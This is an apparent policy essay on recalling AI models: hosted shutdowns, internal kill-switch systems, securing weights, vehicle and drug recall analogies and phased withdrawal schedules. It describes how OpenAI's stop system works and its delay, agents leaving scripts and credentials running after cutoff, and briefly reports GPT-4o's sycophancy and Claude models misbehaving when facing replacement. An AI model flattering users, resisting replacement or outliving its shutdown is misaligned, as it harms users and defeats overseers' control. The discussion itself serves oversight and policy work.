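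Anthropic received the US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026. The company disabled both models for all customers without a notice period and told them in a public statement.

Fable 5 also ran inside other companies' products. GitHub (2026) suspended it in Copilot, a coding assistant, on the day of the order, three days after adding it, but kept other Claude models available. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told developers who used the model through Vercel's service that the company did not know whether access would return. LLM Gateway, a similar service, had offered Fable 5 through both Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. According to its *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, it closed both routes over what it called a usage-policy matter.

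A recall order should therefore bind every company that hosts or resells the model, and each developer should have to give the regulator an up-to-date list of these companies. Customers also need to prepare for orders that restrict only some users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers as well as developers should consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

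Resellers also have to decide how to handle requests for the missing model. LLM Gateway returned a clear error when a customer asked for Fable 5 by name, and its automatic routing skipped the model. Switching customers to a substitute keeps their software running, but resellers need to tell them about the switch. Otherwise, a hospital that tested its software with one model could find out months later that it has been using another.

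For a minor defect, the developer can warn users in advance. If the danger is serious, advance notice would also give attackers a last chance to use the model and competitors one to collect its answers for distillation. The developer should then wait until access ends to tell users, and explain why it ended, what substitutes are available and how to retrieve their files. The developer may also need to warn people harmed by someone who exploited the defect. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Similar records could show who had exploited a defect and against whom.

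The return also took several steps. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products on 1 July and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. For the first week, subscribers on several plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed on X that the restrictions had ended (Bove, 2026). A regulator should always confirm a model's return publicly, so that cloud partners don't have to rely on the developer's word.

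### Stopping internal use

A developer that ends public access to a model may still be using it internally to write code, grade other models during training or prepare data. The developer needs a way to find and stop all of these uses.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how the system works. Each job has an identifier, and staff or a monitoring system can mark a job as stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The software stores recent permissions for a short time, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying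 to remove this delay.

The 35-second figure applies only to OpenAI's internal research. The company says its public services run on a more centralised system with separate arrangements for taking a model down. The figure also excludes the time it takes people or monitors to detect a problem and decide to act.

Even a 35-second delay matters when many copies are running. If 1,000 copies each write 100 tokens a second, they will produce 3.5 million tokens in that time. Cutting off the model also doesn't stop programs it has already started. An agent may have left a script running on another machine or created a new password, so the recall team has to stop those programs and cancel every password and access key the agent could have used.

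If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until Control Room works again. A public service should probably have a second control system that takes over if the first fails, and refuse requests only if both fail, so that a single fault doesn't cut off every customer.

Internal use can resume in stages. When OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model in the summer of 2026, it used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring that followed whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

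### Securing the weights and confirming the shutdown

The developer next has to account for every copy of the weights, which may be in several data centres, in backups and with cloud partners. The order should also cover checkpoints (versions saved during training), fine-tuned versions, and smaller models distilled from the recalled one, because any of these may have the same dangerous ability. Cloud partners should erase their copies, and the developer should keep only one or two in secure storage.

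Inspectors should confirm the shutdown by trying to use the model through every service that offered it. To check that nobody is selling it under another name, they should also send other services questions that the recalled model answers in a distinctive way. Inside the data centres, they can compare job logs with the amount of computing in use.

Searching storage for the registered hash will find exact copies but miss a copy that someone has fine-tuned or compressed to run on cheaper chips. So although inspectors can show that a service is off, they can't prove that no engineer kept a copy. To learn whether one did, they have to rely on records of who opened the files and on whistleblowers.

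### A correction in practice: GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early view was that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

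OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline, and The Decoder (2025) adds the order in which customers got the old version back.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Released the update |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | Watched early use and read users' feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation |
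| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | Finished the change for free users overnight, with paying users due later that day |

The new instructions quickly reduced the harm while OpenAI prepared a complete repair. Restoring the old version took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. A recall plan should have both steps ready, and the earlier version should be able to serve every customer at short notice.

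OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem and less than two to reverse it, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a faster rollback. Better monitoring might also have caught the problem before release. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

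The company hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who noticed something odd couldn't easily connect it with a new version. During a pause, a public log of changes to each exempt model would help users report problems sooner.

For a more dangerous defect, the developer should roll out the safe version in order of risk, starting with customers whose agents can run code or move money. Changing the default model won't affect business customers who have chosen to stay on a particular dated version, so the developer has to deal with them separately.

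### What vehicle recalls show about reaching owners

Carmakers have a harder job than the developer of a hosted model because they have to persuade owners to bring in their cars. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), 61% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8% for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022.

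Newer vehicles have a much higher completion rate, about 87%, because their owners still visit dealers for servicing and the dealers know how to contact them. The 2025 report's table of completion rates by age shows 34% for recalls whose oldest vehicles were four to nine years old and 63% for those with vehicles of ten years or more, but the report's figures by model year suggest that these two rows are swapped.

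Recalls also reach more vehicles when the repair is available quickly. About 80% of vehicles get the repair when the manufacturer offers it within 60 days of reporting the defect, but only roughly 50% do when it takes a year. NHTSA suspects that owners who are told to wait become frustrated or lose interest.

A Toyota recall of 1,716 vehicles whose driver's airbags might not inflate shows the usual slowdown in repairs. NHTSA (2026) lists 660 repairs in the first quarterly report and a total of 1,389, or 81% of the vehicles, by the sixth. Leaving out the 141 vehicles that Toyota listed as unreachable or removed from the recall, as NHTSA's formula appears to allow, raises the rate to 88%. A regulator of AI models should keep missing copies in the count, because they may be the most dangerous ones.

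The recall of Takata airbags was the largest and most complicated in US history. The airbags can explode when they inflate and throw metal fragments into the car. The recall covered roughly 37 million vehicles and 50 million airbags, according to NHTSA. The Truth About Cars' *Decade-Long Recall Effort Leaves Millions of Airbags Unrepaired* cites a count by Carfax, a vehicle history company, of more than 6.4 million US vehicles that still had the airbags ten years after the recall began. In February 2026, about 225,000 Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles still needed the repair, and the manufacturer had told their owners to stop driving them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026).

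Many vehicle owners never received their recall notices. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not have been receiving its notices. In older recalls, the owner or the owner's address changes each year for up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times the repair rate of manufacturers' notices alone, partly because people trusted the sender. In Virginia, 37,000 emails to toll-road account holders did eight to ten times better than other methods.

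Australia went further and temporarily refused to register cars that still had the faulty airbags. Its recall reached 99.9% completion. Owners who ignored recall letters still needed registration to drive. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make access to cloud computing depend on removing a recalled model.

Recalls by software update spare owners a trip to the dealer. NHTSA's reports don't include a separate completion rate for them, but Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 shows that installing an update doesn't guarantee a repair. Tesla sent the cars new software meant to keep drivers attentive while they used Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily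 reverse it.

Delivering a correction is even easier with a hosted model, because the developer changes its own computers. The regulator should still test whether the correction works, and customers should not be able to turn it off.

### Why nobody can fully recall an open-weight model

A downloaded model works without any further contact with its developer. Hosting sites count downloads, but the counts don't show how many people have the model, because one company may download the same files a hundred times and one person may share a copy with a thousand others. Holders don't renew a registration or visit a dealer, as car owners do, and they can keep the model secretly at almost no cost.

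Some companies see the risk of a recall as a reason to prefer open weights. Kilo, which makes coding tools, points out that a government directive can take a hosted model offline worldwide within a day but can't reach a copy on a customer's own disk. Each recall of a hosted model will give businesses more reason to depend on models that nobody can recall.

In April 2024, Microsoft tried to withdraw two open-weight models from its WizardLM-2 family about a day after publishing them. Its researchers explained that they had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and soon posted them elsewhere. The larger model also came with an irrevocable licence that allowed anyone to copy and share it. Microsoft kept control only of a third model, which it had announced but not yet published.

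Governments and developers can still make a recalled open-weight model harder to get and harder to run at scale. Hosting sites can remove the original files and use the hash to find exact copies under other names. People will still share copies privately, but most casual users will choose a model that is easier to find. If the developer can publish a safer version on the same day, many existing users will have a reason to switch. Vehicle recalls suggest that people respond less to a warning that comes without a remedy.

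Cloud companies can refuse to run the model for large customers. This works best against dangers that need many copies, because small numbers of copies are easier to run in secret. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so just loading it requires seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Someone could run one copy on a cluster smaller than the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored, but a thousand copies would need about 7,000 chips, which are much harder to hide.

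A government can also ban the model from its own computers and those of its contractors. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove security software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. They had 30 days to find it, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin. A similar order would protect agencies from a model that makes dangerous mistakes or contains a hidden fault, but it would not stop criminals from using the model to do harm.

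### What the remaining copies can do

Suppose 10,000 people have a copy of a recalled model and the recall removes 99% of the copies, leaving 100. If each copy causes about the same amount of everyday harm, such as bad medical advice, the total harm also falls by about 99%. Vehicle recalls work this way because each faulty airbag endangers only the people near it. Repairing 65% of the cars removes about 65% of the danger, or more if dealers repair the riskiest cars first.

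One copy of a model is enough for some harms, such as help with making a biological weapon. If each of N holders independently has a probability q of causing a catastrophe in a year, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Yearly chance per holder | With 10,000 copies | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 5% | Nearly 100% | 99.4% |

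The recall cuts the danger by 99% in the first row, even though one copy would be enough for a catastrophe, but has almost no effect in the last row. The calculation assumes that the recall removes copies at random, which is optimistic because the people who obey a recall are mostly those who were never going to misuse the model. If 20 of the 10,000 holders are criminals and all of them keep their copies, a 99% recall doesn't reduce the number of criminals who have the model.

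The remaining copies can also multiply. If every holder shares the files once, the number of copies doubles, and seven doublings are enough to bring 100 copies back above 10,000. A recall of an open-weight model therefore has to continue for years, with repeated searches of hosting sites. Where a single copy is enough to cause harm, governments should put more of their effort into protecting the targets, for example by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

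The same arithmetic applies to hosted models if someone steals the weights. A developer that discovers a theft should treat the model as partly open, even if it has switched off its own service.

### Disabling, sealing or deleting the weights

Once a hosted model is offline, somebody has to decide what happens to its weights.

| Method | What the developer does | Time needed to restore the model | Main remaining risk |
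|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Stops running the model but leaves the files in place | Minutes to days | Staff or intruders restart or copy it |
| Sealing | Encrypts the weights and gives the key to outside custodians | Days | Hidden copies, or loss of the key |
| Deleting | Destroys every known copy | As long as it takes to train the model again | Hidden copies, and no means of studying the model |

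Disabling and sealing a model keeps its recall reversible. Fable 5 could return in July 2026 because Anthropic had only disabled it. If the government had ordered deletion on 12 June, Anthropic would have destroyed a model that officials cleared 18 days later.

During a pause, deletion is even harder to undo, because retraining the model would probably break the ban on new training. Deletion would also destroy evidence. Investigators may need to run the model to find out why it failed, and a court hearing the developer's appeal may want an independent test. If the developer had fine-tuned other models from the deleted one, evaluators would lose the original they need for comparison.

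If a developer deletes every copy of a model's weights, nobody can steal them or secretly restart the model. But inspectors can't easily confirm the deletion, so a dishonest developer could keep a hidden copy while an honest one would lose the model for good.

US regulators have ordered deletion for a different reason. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms developed with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders stopped the companies from profiting from data they should never have used. Sealing the models would also have kept them out of use, but it would have left the companies with something valuable that they might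 later recover. A safety recall isn't meant to take away profits, so deletion shouldn't be the default.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any model later used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included researchers' interest in old models, users' attachment to particular ones, and tests in which Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement. Anthropic could disable or seal a model without breaking the promise, because it may keep a model in storage without letting anyone use it. An order to delete a model would conflict with the promise, and the law should state that the order prevails.

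Most withdrawn models should start out disabled. If the danger is serious, the regulator should have the weights sealed within days and the key divided among several custodians. A standard cryptographic method can split a key into five parts so that any three can reconstruct it but two reveal nothing. The developer, the regulator, a court and two independent laboratories could each hold one part. No single custodian could then restart the model, and it could still be recovered if one or two parts were lost.

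Deletion should require a separate order, made after any appeal, with a finding that the risk of theft outweighs the value of keeping the model. That might be true of a model whose main use is designing biological weapons, or one held by a bankrupt company that can no longer pay for security. Before deletion, the regulator should preserve the test results, the records of how the developer trained the model, and the model's hash, which lets inspectors recognise an exact copy if one turns up.

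## What withdrawal costs and how to phase it

A regulator that withdraws a model disrupts everyone who relies on it. The amount of disruption depends on how long users have to switch and what they can switch to. Evidence is scarce because governments have rarely taken a popular model away. The best evidence comes from Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and the US military's removal of Claude in 2026.

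### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded. Because the ban was sudden and covered only one country, economists could estimate its effect on Italians' work by comparing the change in Italy with the change in neighbouring countries over the same days. Subtracting one change from the other removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as the approach of Easter.

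The earliest result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in Italy in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. But only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

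A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. It found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians closed fewer issues (logged bugs and requests). Their daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4%. Less experienced users produced slightly more without ChatGPT, possibly because the 2023 model gave them faulty code that they struggled to correct.

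A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a real loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. When Italians lost access, their productivity (measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes) fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

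The two studies disagree about beginners, who lost the most productivity according to Bonabi and colleagues. The length of time studied may partly explain the disagreement. In four days a programmer can finish work already under way, but over four weeks the missing help affects whole projects. The longer period is more relevant to a regulator, since a withdrawal during a pause could last for years.

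Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. Four weeks without a chatbot could hardly have destroyed that much value, so the drop probably reflects expectations more than lost work. Shareholders may have feared a longer ban or further restrictions. A later paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian financial analysts used AI less during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

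Many Italians got around the ban. Within days, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub's Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. The studies therefore measured the effects of losing one product among several, when users could easily regain access to it.

### Why people depend on models more now

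When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the product was four months old, and people mostly used it by typing a question and copying the answer. A programmer who lost access could go back to searching the web. Companies have since built models into products and given agents whole tasks. If a company loses a coding agent in 2026, it may have nobody free to do the work, or nobody who fully understands the code the agent wrote.

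Much of this use is also invisible to the people who depend on it. In a report on Chinese models written with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives examples such as a pharmacy's text about a prescription or a chatbot that rebooks a trip. Behind these services, models summarise customer records and sort support requests. If a regulator withdraws a model and a prescription is late as a result, the patient will not know why.

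### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The largest forced removal so far arose from a contract dispute rather than a defect. Anthropic's contract barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred its products from defence work.

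Claude was hard to replace. It was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and an official conceded that rivals "are just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fortune (2026) that the department's leaders were alarmed to find they depended so heavily on one supplier with no alternative.

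Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows how the deadline moved as the order passed down the hierarchy.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | The chief information officer allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
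| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 29 September |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies its contractors | 1 September |

A contractor that first heard on 9 July had 54 days left, because the organizations above it had used up the rest of the time. It then had to find out where it was using Claude. Software companies buy from and build on one another, so a customer may not know that a program relies on Anthropic.

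The Pentagon allowed few exceptions. According to CBS News, only the chief information officer could grant one, and only for mission-critical national security work with no viable alternative. The unit requesting it also had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes the memo as reserving exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

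Early reports suggested that replacing Claude would be slow and costly. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. An official said staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software. Some staff deliberately delayed the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, anticipating a settlement.

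The military moved faster than Saunders had predicted. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had fast-tracked the migration of classified work. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. The removal took just under eight months. No total cost has been published. A migration that meets its deadline can still leave people with worse tools.

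The courts added to the uncertainty. In August, a California judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a different law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Contractors had to decide whether to replace Claude permanently or rebuild their systems so that it could return. Deciding an appeal before most customers have to switch would spare them that choice.

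### Removing a model built into other products

Finding a model is harder still when its weights are open. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that American companies can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee compares such models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

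Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, takes the report to mean that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, those words describe foreign technology in general, such as telecoms equipment and drones. According to the report, replacing adapted AI models "can take months of work" after somebody has traced them. It is plausible that removal would take years across the whole economy, but that estimate is extrapolated from hardware that workers had to take down from towers.

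The report's most useful remedy for someone drafting a pause is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. If sellers had to provide one, a hospital could learn within a day of a recall which of its systems were affected, without having to ask its suppliers as the Pentagon's contractors did.

### When users are attached to a model

Withdrawing a model can harm users in ways that productivity figures don't measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users complained that their work no longer came out the same way, and others wrote about the loss as if a friend had died. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, and Sam Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

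The company tried again to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands signed petitions, but this time the retirement went ahead.

Users' reaction to losing GPT-4o is evidence of a loss, but it is a poor argument for keeping a model in use. OpenAI had partly reversed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and a model may be harming a user who cannot bear to lose it. Such users still need some warning, a way to save their conversations and information about where to get help, because sudden removal could hurt them even if the model was bad for them.

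### What people use instead

Users who lose a model rarely stop using AI, so a recall can make people less safe if they switch to a worse model. When ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, users could still reach it through a VPN, with the same safeguards. A VPN wouldn't restore access after a worldwide recall, so users would have to choose a different model.

Some of the alternatives are dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing could remove its safeguards.

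A regulator can work out how much bad substitution would cancel the benefit of a recall. Let h be the average harm per user from the withdrawn model, g the harm from a safer substitute and u the harm from an unsafe one. If everyone switches to one or the other, the recall increases total harm when the share who choose the unsafe model is greater than

(h − g) / (u − g)

Suppose the safer substitute does half as much harm as the withdrawn model and the unsafe one does five times as much. Withdrawal then increases total harm if more than about 11% of users (0.5/4.5) switch to the unsafe substitute and the rest switch to the safer one. If the unsafe substitute does only twice as much harm as the withdrawn model, the threshold rises to 33%. Because a few determined attackers may cause most of the harm, the regulator should do this calculation separately for them.

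A recall also shouldn't make the safer substitute hard to get. If the older hosted model is slow, expensive or limited to a few questions a day, more people will look elsewhere.

### Germany's reactors

Germany's nuclear moratorium is the best-studied case of a government that shut down a working technology for safety and caused harm through what replaced it. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered a three-month moratorium and took eight older reactors offline for testing. By May it had decided to phase out nuclear power by 2022, and the eight reactors never restarted.

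*The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the cost of closing ten reactors. It uses a machine learning model, trained on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants from 2010 to 2017, to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, which the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts at over 1,000 a year. Wholesale electricity prices rose by about 4%, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*.

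In the published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give a more cautious estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

Some defenders of Germany's nuclear phase-out dispute that it raised emissions. Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, points out that emissions from German power plants fell by more than 15% between 2010 and 2017. From 2010 to 2018, yearly nuclear output fell by 64.6 terawatt-hours while yearly wind and solar output grew by 91.8. Both accounts can be true, because emissions can fall and still be higher than if the new wind and solar power had replaced coal instead of nuclear.

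The main disagreement is over whether Germany would have built as much renewable power if it had kept its reactors running. Morris thinks it wouldn't have. Deschenes, in *Out of phase*, says the finding about coal and imports holds even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. But if nearly all of the growth in renewables depended on closing the reactors, the true cost of closing them would be much lower.

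WePlanet (2026), which campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, which is higher than the economists' estimate. Its figure covers all 17 reactors over about 15 years and assumes that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, replaced their output. The economists' estimate covers ten reactors and allows for imports.

The phase-out remained popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. People notice a nuclear accident, but nobody can identify the particular people killed by extra coal smoke. An AI regulator will face the same imbalance. The public will blame it for an attack by a model it left in use, but probably not for fraud by people who switched to an open-weight model after a recall. The regulator should therefore publish an estimate of the harm from substitutes before it orders a withdrawal, and check the estimate afterwards.

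### The case that disruption is overstated

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that a source close to Palantir called switching models simple, though the magazine has doubts. Models accept instructions in ordinary language, so a developer can often switch a program to a different one and fix whatever breaks. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI had a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. One senior official sympathised with frustrated programmers but said they shouldn't rely on a single tool.

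The evidence partly supports this view. Overall output on GitHub barely changed in the first days of Italy's ban, and the Pentagon finished sooner than early forecasts predicted. Some of the most pessimistic predictions came from people who liked Claude and hoped the order would fail.

However, in both cases users could switch to a rival of similar quality. Disruption is therefore probably modest when a regulator withdraws one model, but much larger when it withdraws every model of the same strength, because users then have no comparable replacement.

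### Notice and a fallback

Anthropic's normal policy promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Sixty days is a reasonable starting point for a recall where the danger is real but not immediate. The order should go to every developer, host and business customer on the same day, so that a slow intermediary can't shorten the notice its own customers get. The deadline should be fixed, because extending it gives people reason to expect another extension. This happened when the Pentagon restarted its countdown, which gave everyone 27 more days.

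Every customer that uses a model for important work should already have a fallback, usually an older model. Besides having a contract for the fallback, the customer should run it on real tasks a few times a year, because instructions that work with one model can fail with another. A second model from the same developer is usually easier to adopt, but it won't help if a government bans the whole company, so a hospital or power company should probably also have one from a different developer.

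The fallback must also be lawful. If it is a model just below a risk ceiling, the next recall might include it, and customers would have to switch models twice.

### Exemptions for essential uses

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a good test for exceptions. Rich countries had to stop producing most ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996, but the treaty's members could allow further production for essential uses. They agreed in 1992 that a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. Users also had to minimise emissions and draw on existing stocks first.

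The exemptions mainly benefited people with asthma, whose inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug. Governments applied for specific quantities, and the exemptions shrank as manufacturers developed new inhalers. In the United States, sales of CFC inhalers containing albuterol, the most common asthma drug, ended after 2008. The replacements were feasible for the country, but they were brand-name products that cost patients more. Anupam Jena and colleagues later found that privately insured patients' average payment per prescription had risen from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban.

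The Pentagon's test for keeping Claude was similar, but it had no cap on quantity. An AI exemption should name the task, the users and the maximum number of tokens, and expire after perhaps six months. The task should be about as specific as "checking prescriptions for dangerous interactions at these twelve hospitals", because an exemption for "healthcare" would also cover a hospital's advertising. The exempt service should run without internet access or any other tools the task doesn't need.

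### Weighing a shortage

Drug regulators sometimes leave a faulty product on sale because patients would be worse off without it. In early 2008, American patients had severe reactions to Baxter's heparin, a blood thinner used in surgery and dialysis. Baxter supplied about half the US market, so recalling all of it immediately might also have killed people. The company recalled some batches in January and the rest of its heparin vials at the end of February, after a competitor had confirmed that it could meet demand.

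A regulator can also temporarily accept more risk. In 2021 the FDA found that varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, contained an impurity that might cause cancer. To prevent a shortage, the agency temporarily raised its limit on the impurity from 37 to 185 nanograms a day, because smoking was far more dangerous.

Both methods would suit AI. The regulator could delay part of a recall until another company has enough chips to serve the departing customers. It could also accept, until a set date, a somewhat higher risk score for the fallback than it would for a new exemption. In either case it should publish the end date and its reasons, because otherwise a temporary measure can become permanent.

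### Who pays

Governments often compensate the companies whose products they remove. After years of litigation, Germany agreed in 2021 to pay its nuclear operators about €2.4 billion, partly for investments they had made when the government was promising to extend the reactors' lives. Acting in haste can add to the cost. A court in the state of Hesse had earlier ruled that the 2011 order to shut the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing.

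The government should usually not compensate AI developers for lost profits. Kaplow's argument about legal transitions implies that doing so would encourage companies to release risky models. Customers have a stronger claim to help, especially if they bought a model that the regulator had exempted. Developers should refund unused subscriptions and help business customers switch to a replacement for free. Public money should go first to small providers of essential services, such as rural hospitals, much as Congress paid small carriers to replace Huawei equipment.

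The regulator could pay for this with a levy on developers of exempt models. The levy would also give companies a modest reason to object when a competitor took reckless risks.

### One recall, three schedules

Suppose a regulator withdraws a popular hosted model because it is too good at cyberattacks. No attack is under way, and an older model from the same developer is safe enough to replace it. A hospital uses the withdrawn model to summarise records and check prescriptions. A software company writes code with it and has built the model into a product. A casual user asks it for recipes and talks to it in the evenings.

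| Day | Hospital | Software company | Casual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps existing tasks, with no internet access or new uses | Keeps existing projects on monitored accounts, with security work blocked | Keeps chat, but loses tools that browse or run code |
| 14 | Has listed every system that uses the model | Has listed its uses and begun testing the older model | Moves to the older model and can still download conversations |
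| 30 | Runs both models on past cases, and doctors compare the errors | Moves its product to the older model | No further change |
| 60 | Moves record summaries | Loses access | No further change |
| 120 | Moves prescription checks, or applies for an exemption | No further change | No further change |
| 180 | Loses access, except for an exempt task | No further change | No further change |

Casual users lose access first because they are the easiest users for an attacker to impersonate. Two weeks is long enough for them to save their conversations and get used to the change, and immediately turning off the tools removes much of the danger during that time.

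The software company gets 60 days because automated tests can quickly show whether its code still works. It is also the riskiest of the three to leave connected, since its agents need to run programs. The regulator should end the period early if monitoring finds that someone is using the company's accounts for attacks.

The hospital has the longest schedule because a subtle mistake can injure someone before anyone notices. Its doctors should compare the older model with the one being withdrawn on cases whose outcomes they know, and switch the least dangerous task to the older model first. If the older model misses interactions that the withdrawn one caught, the hospital can apply for an exemption for that task alone.

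Giving different customers different deadlines greatly reduces the total use of the dangerous model. Suppose casual users account for 70% of use, software companies for 25% and hospitals for 5%. Even if each group keeps using the model at its old rate until its last day, the average is

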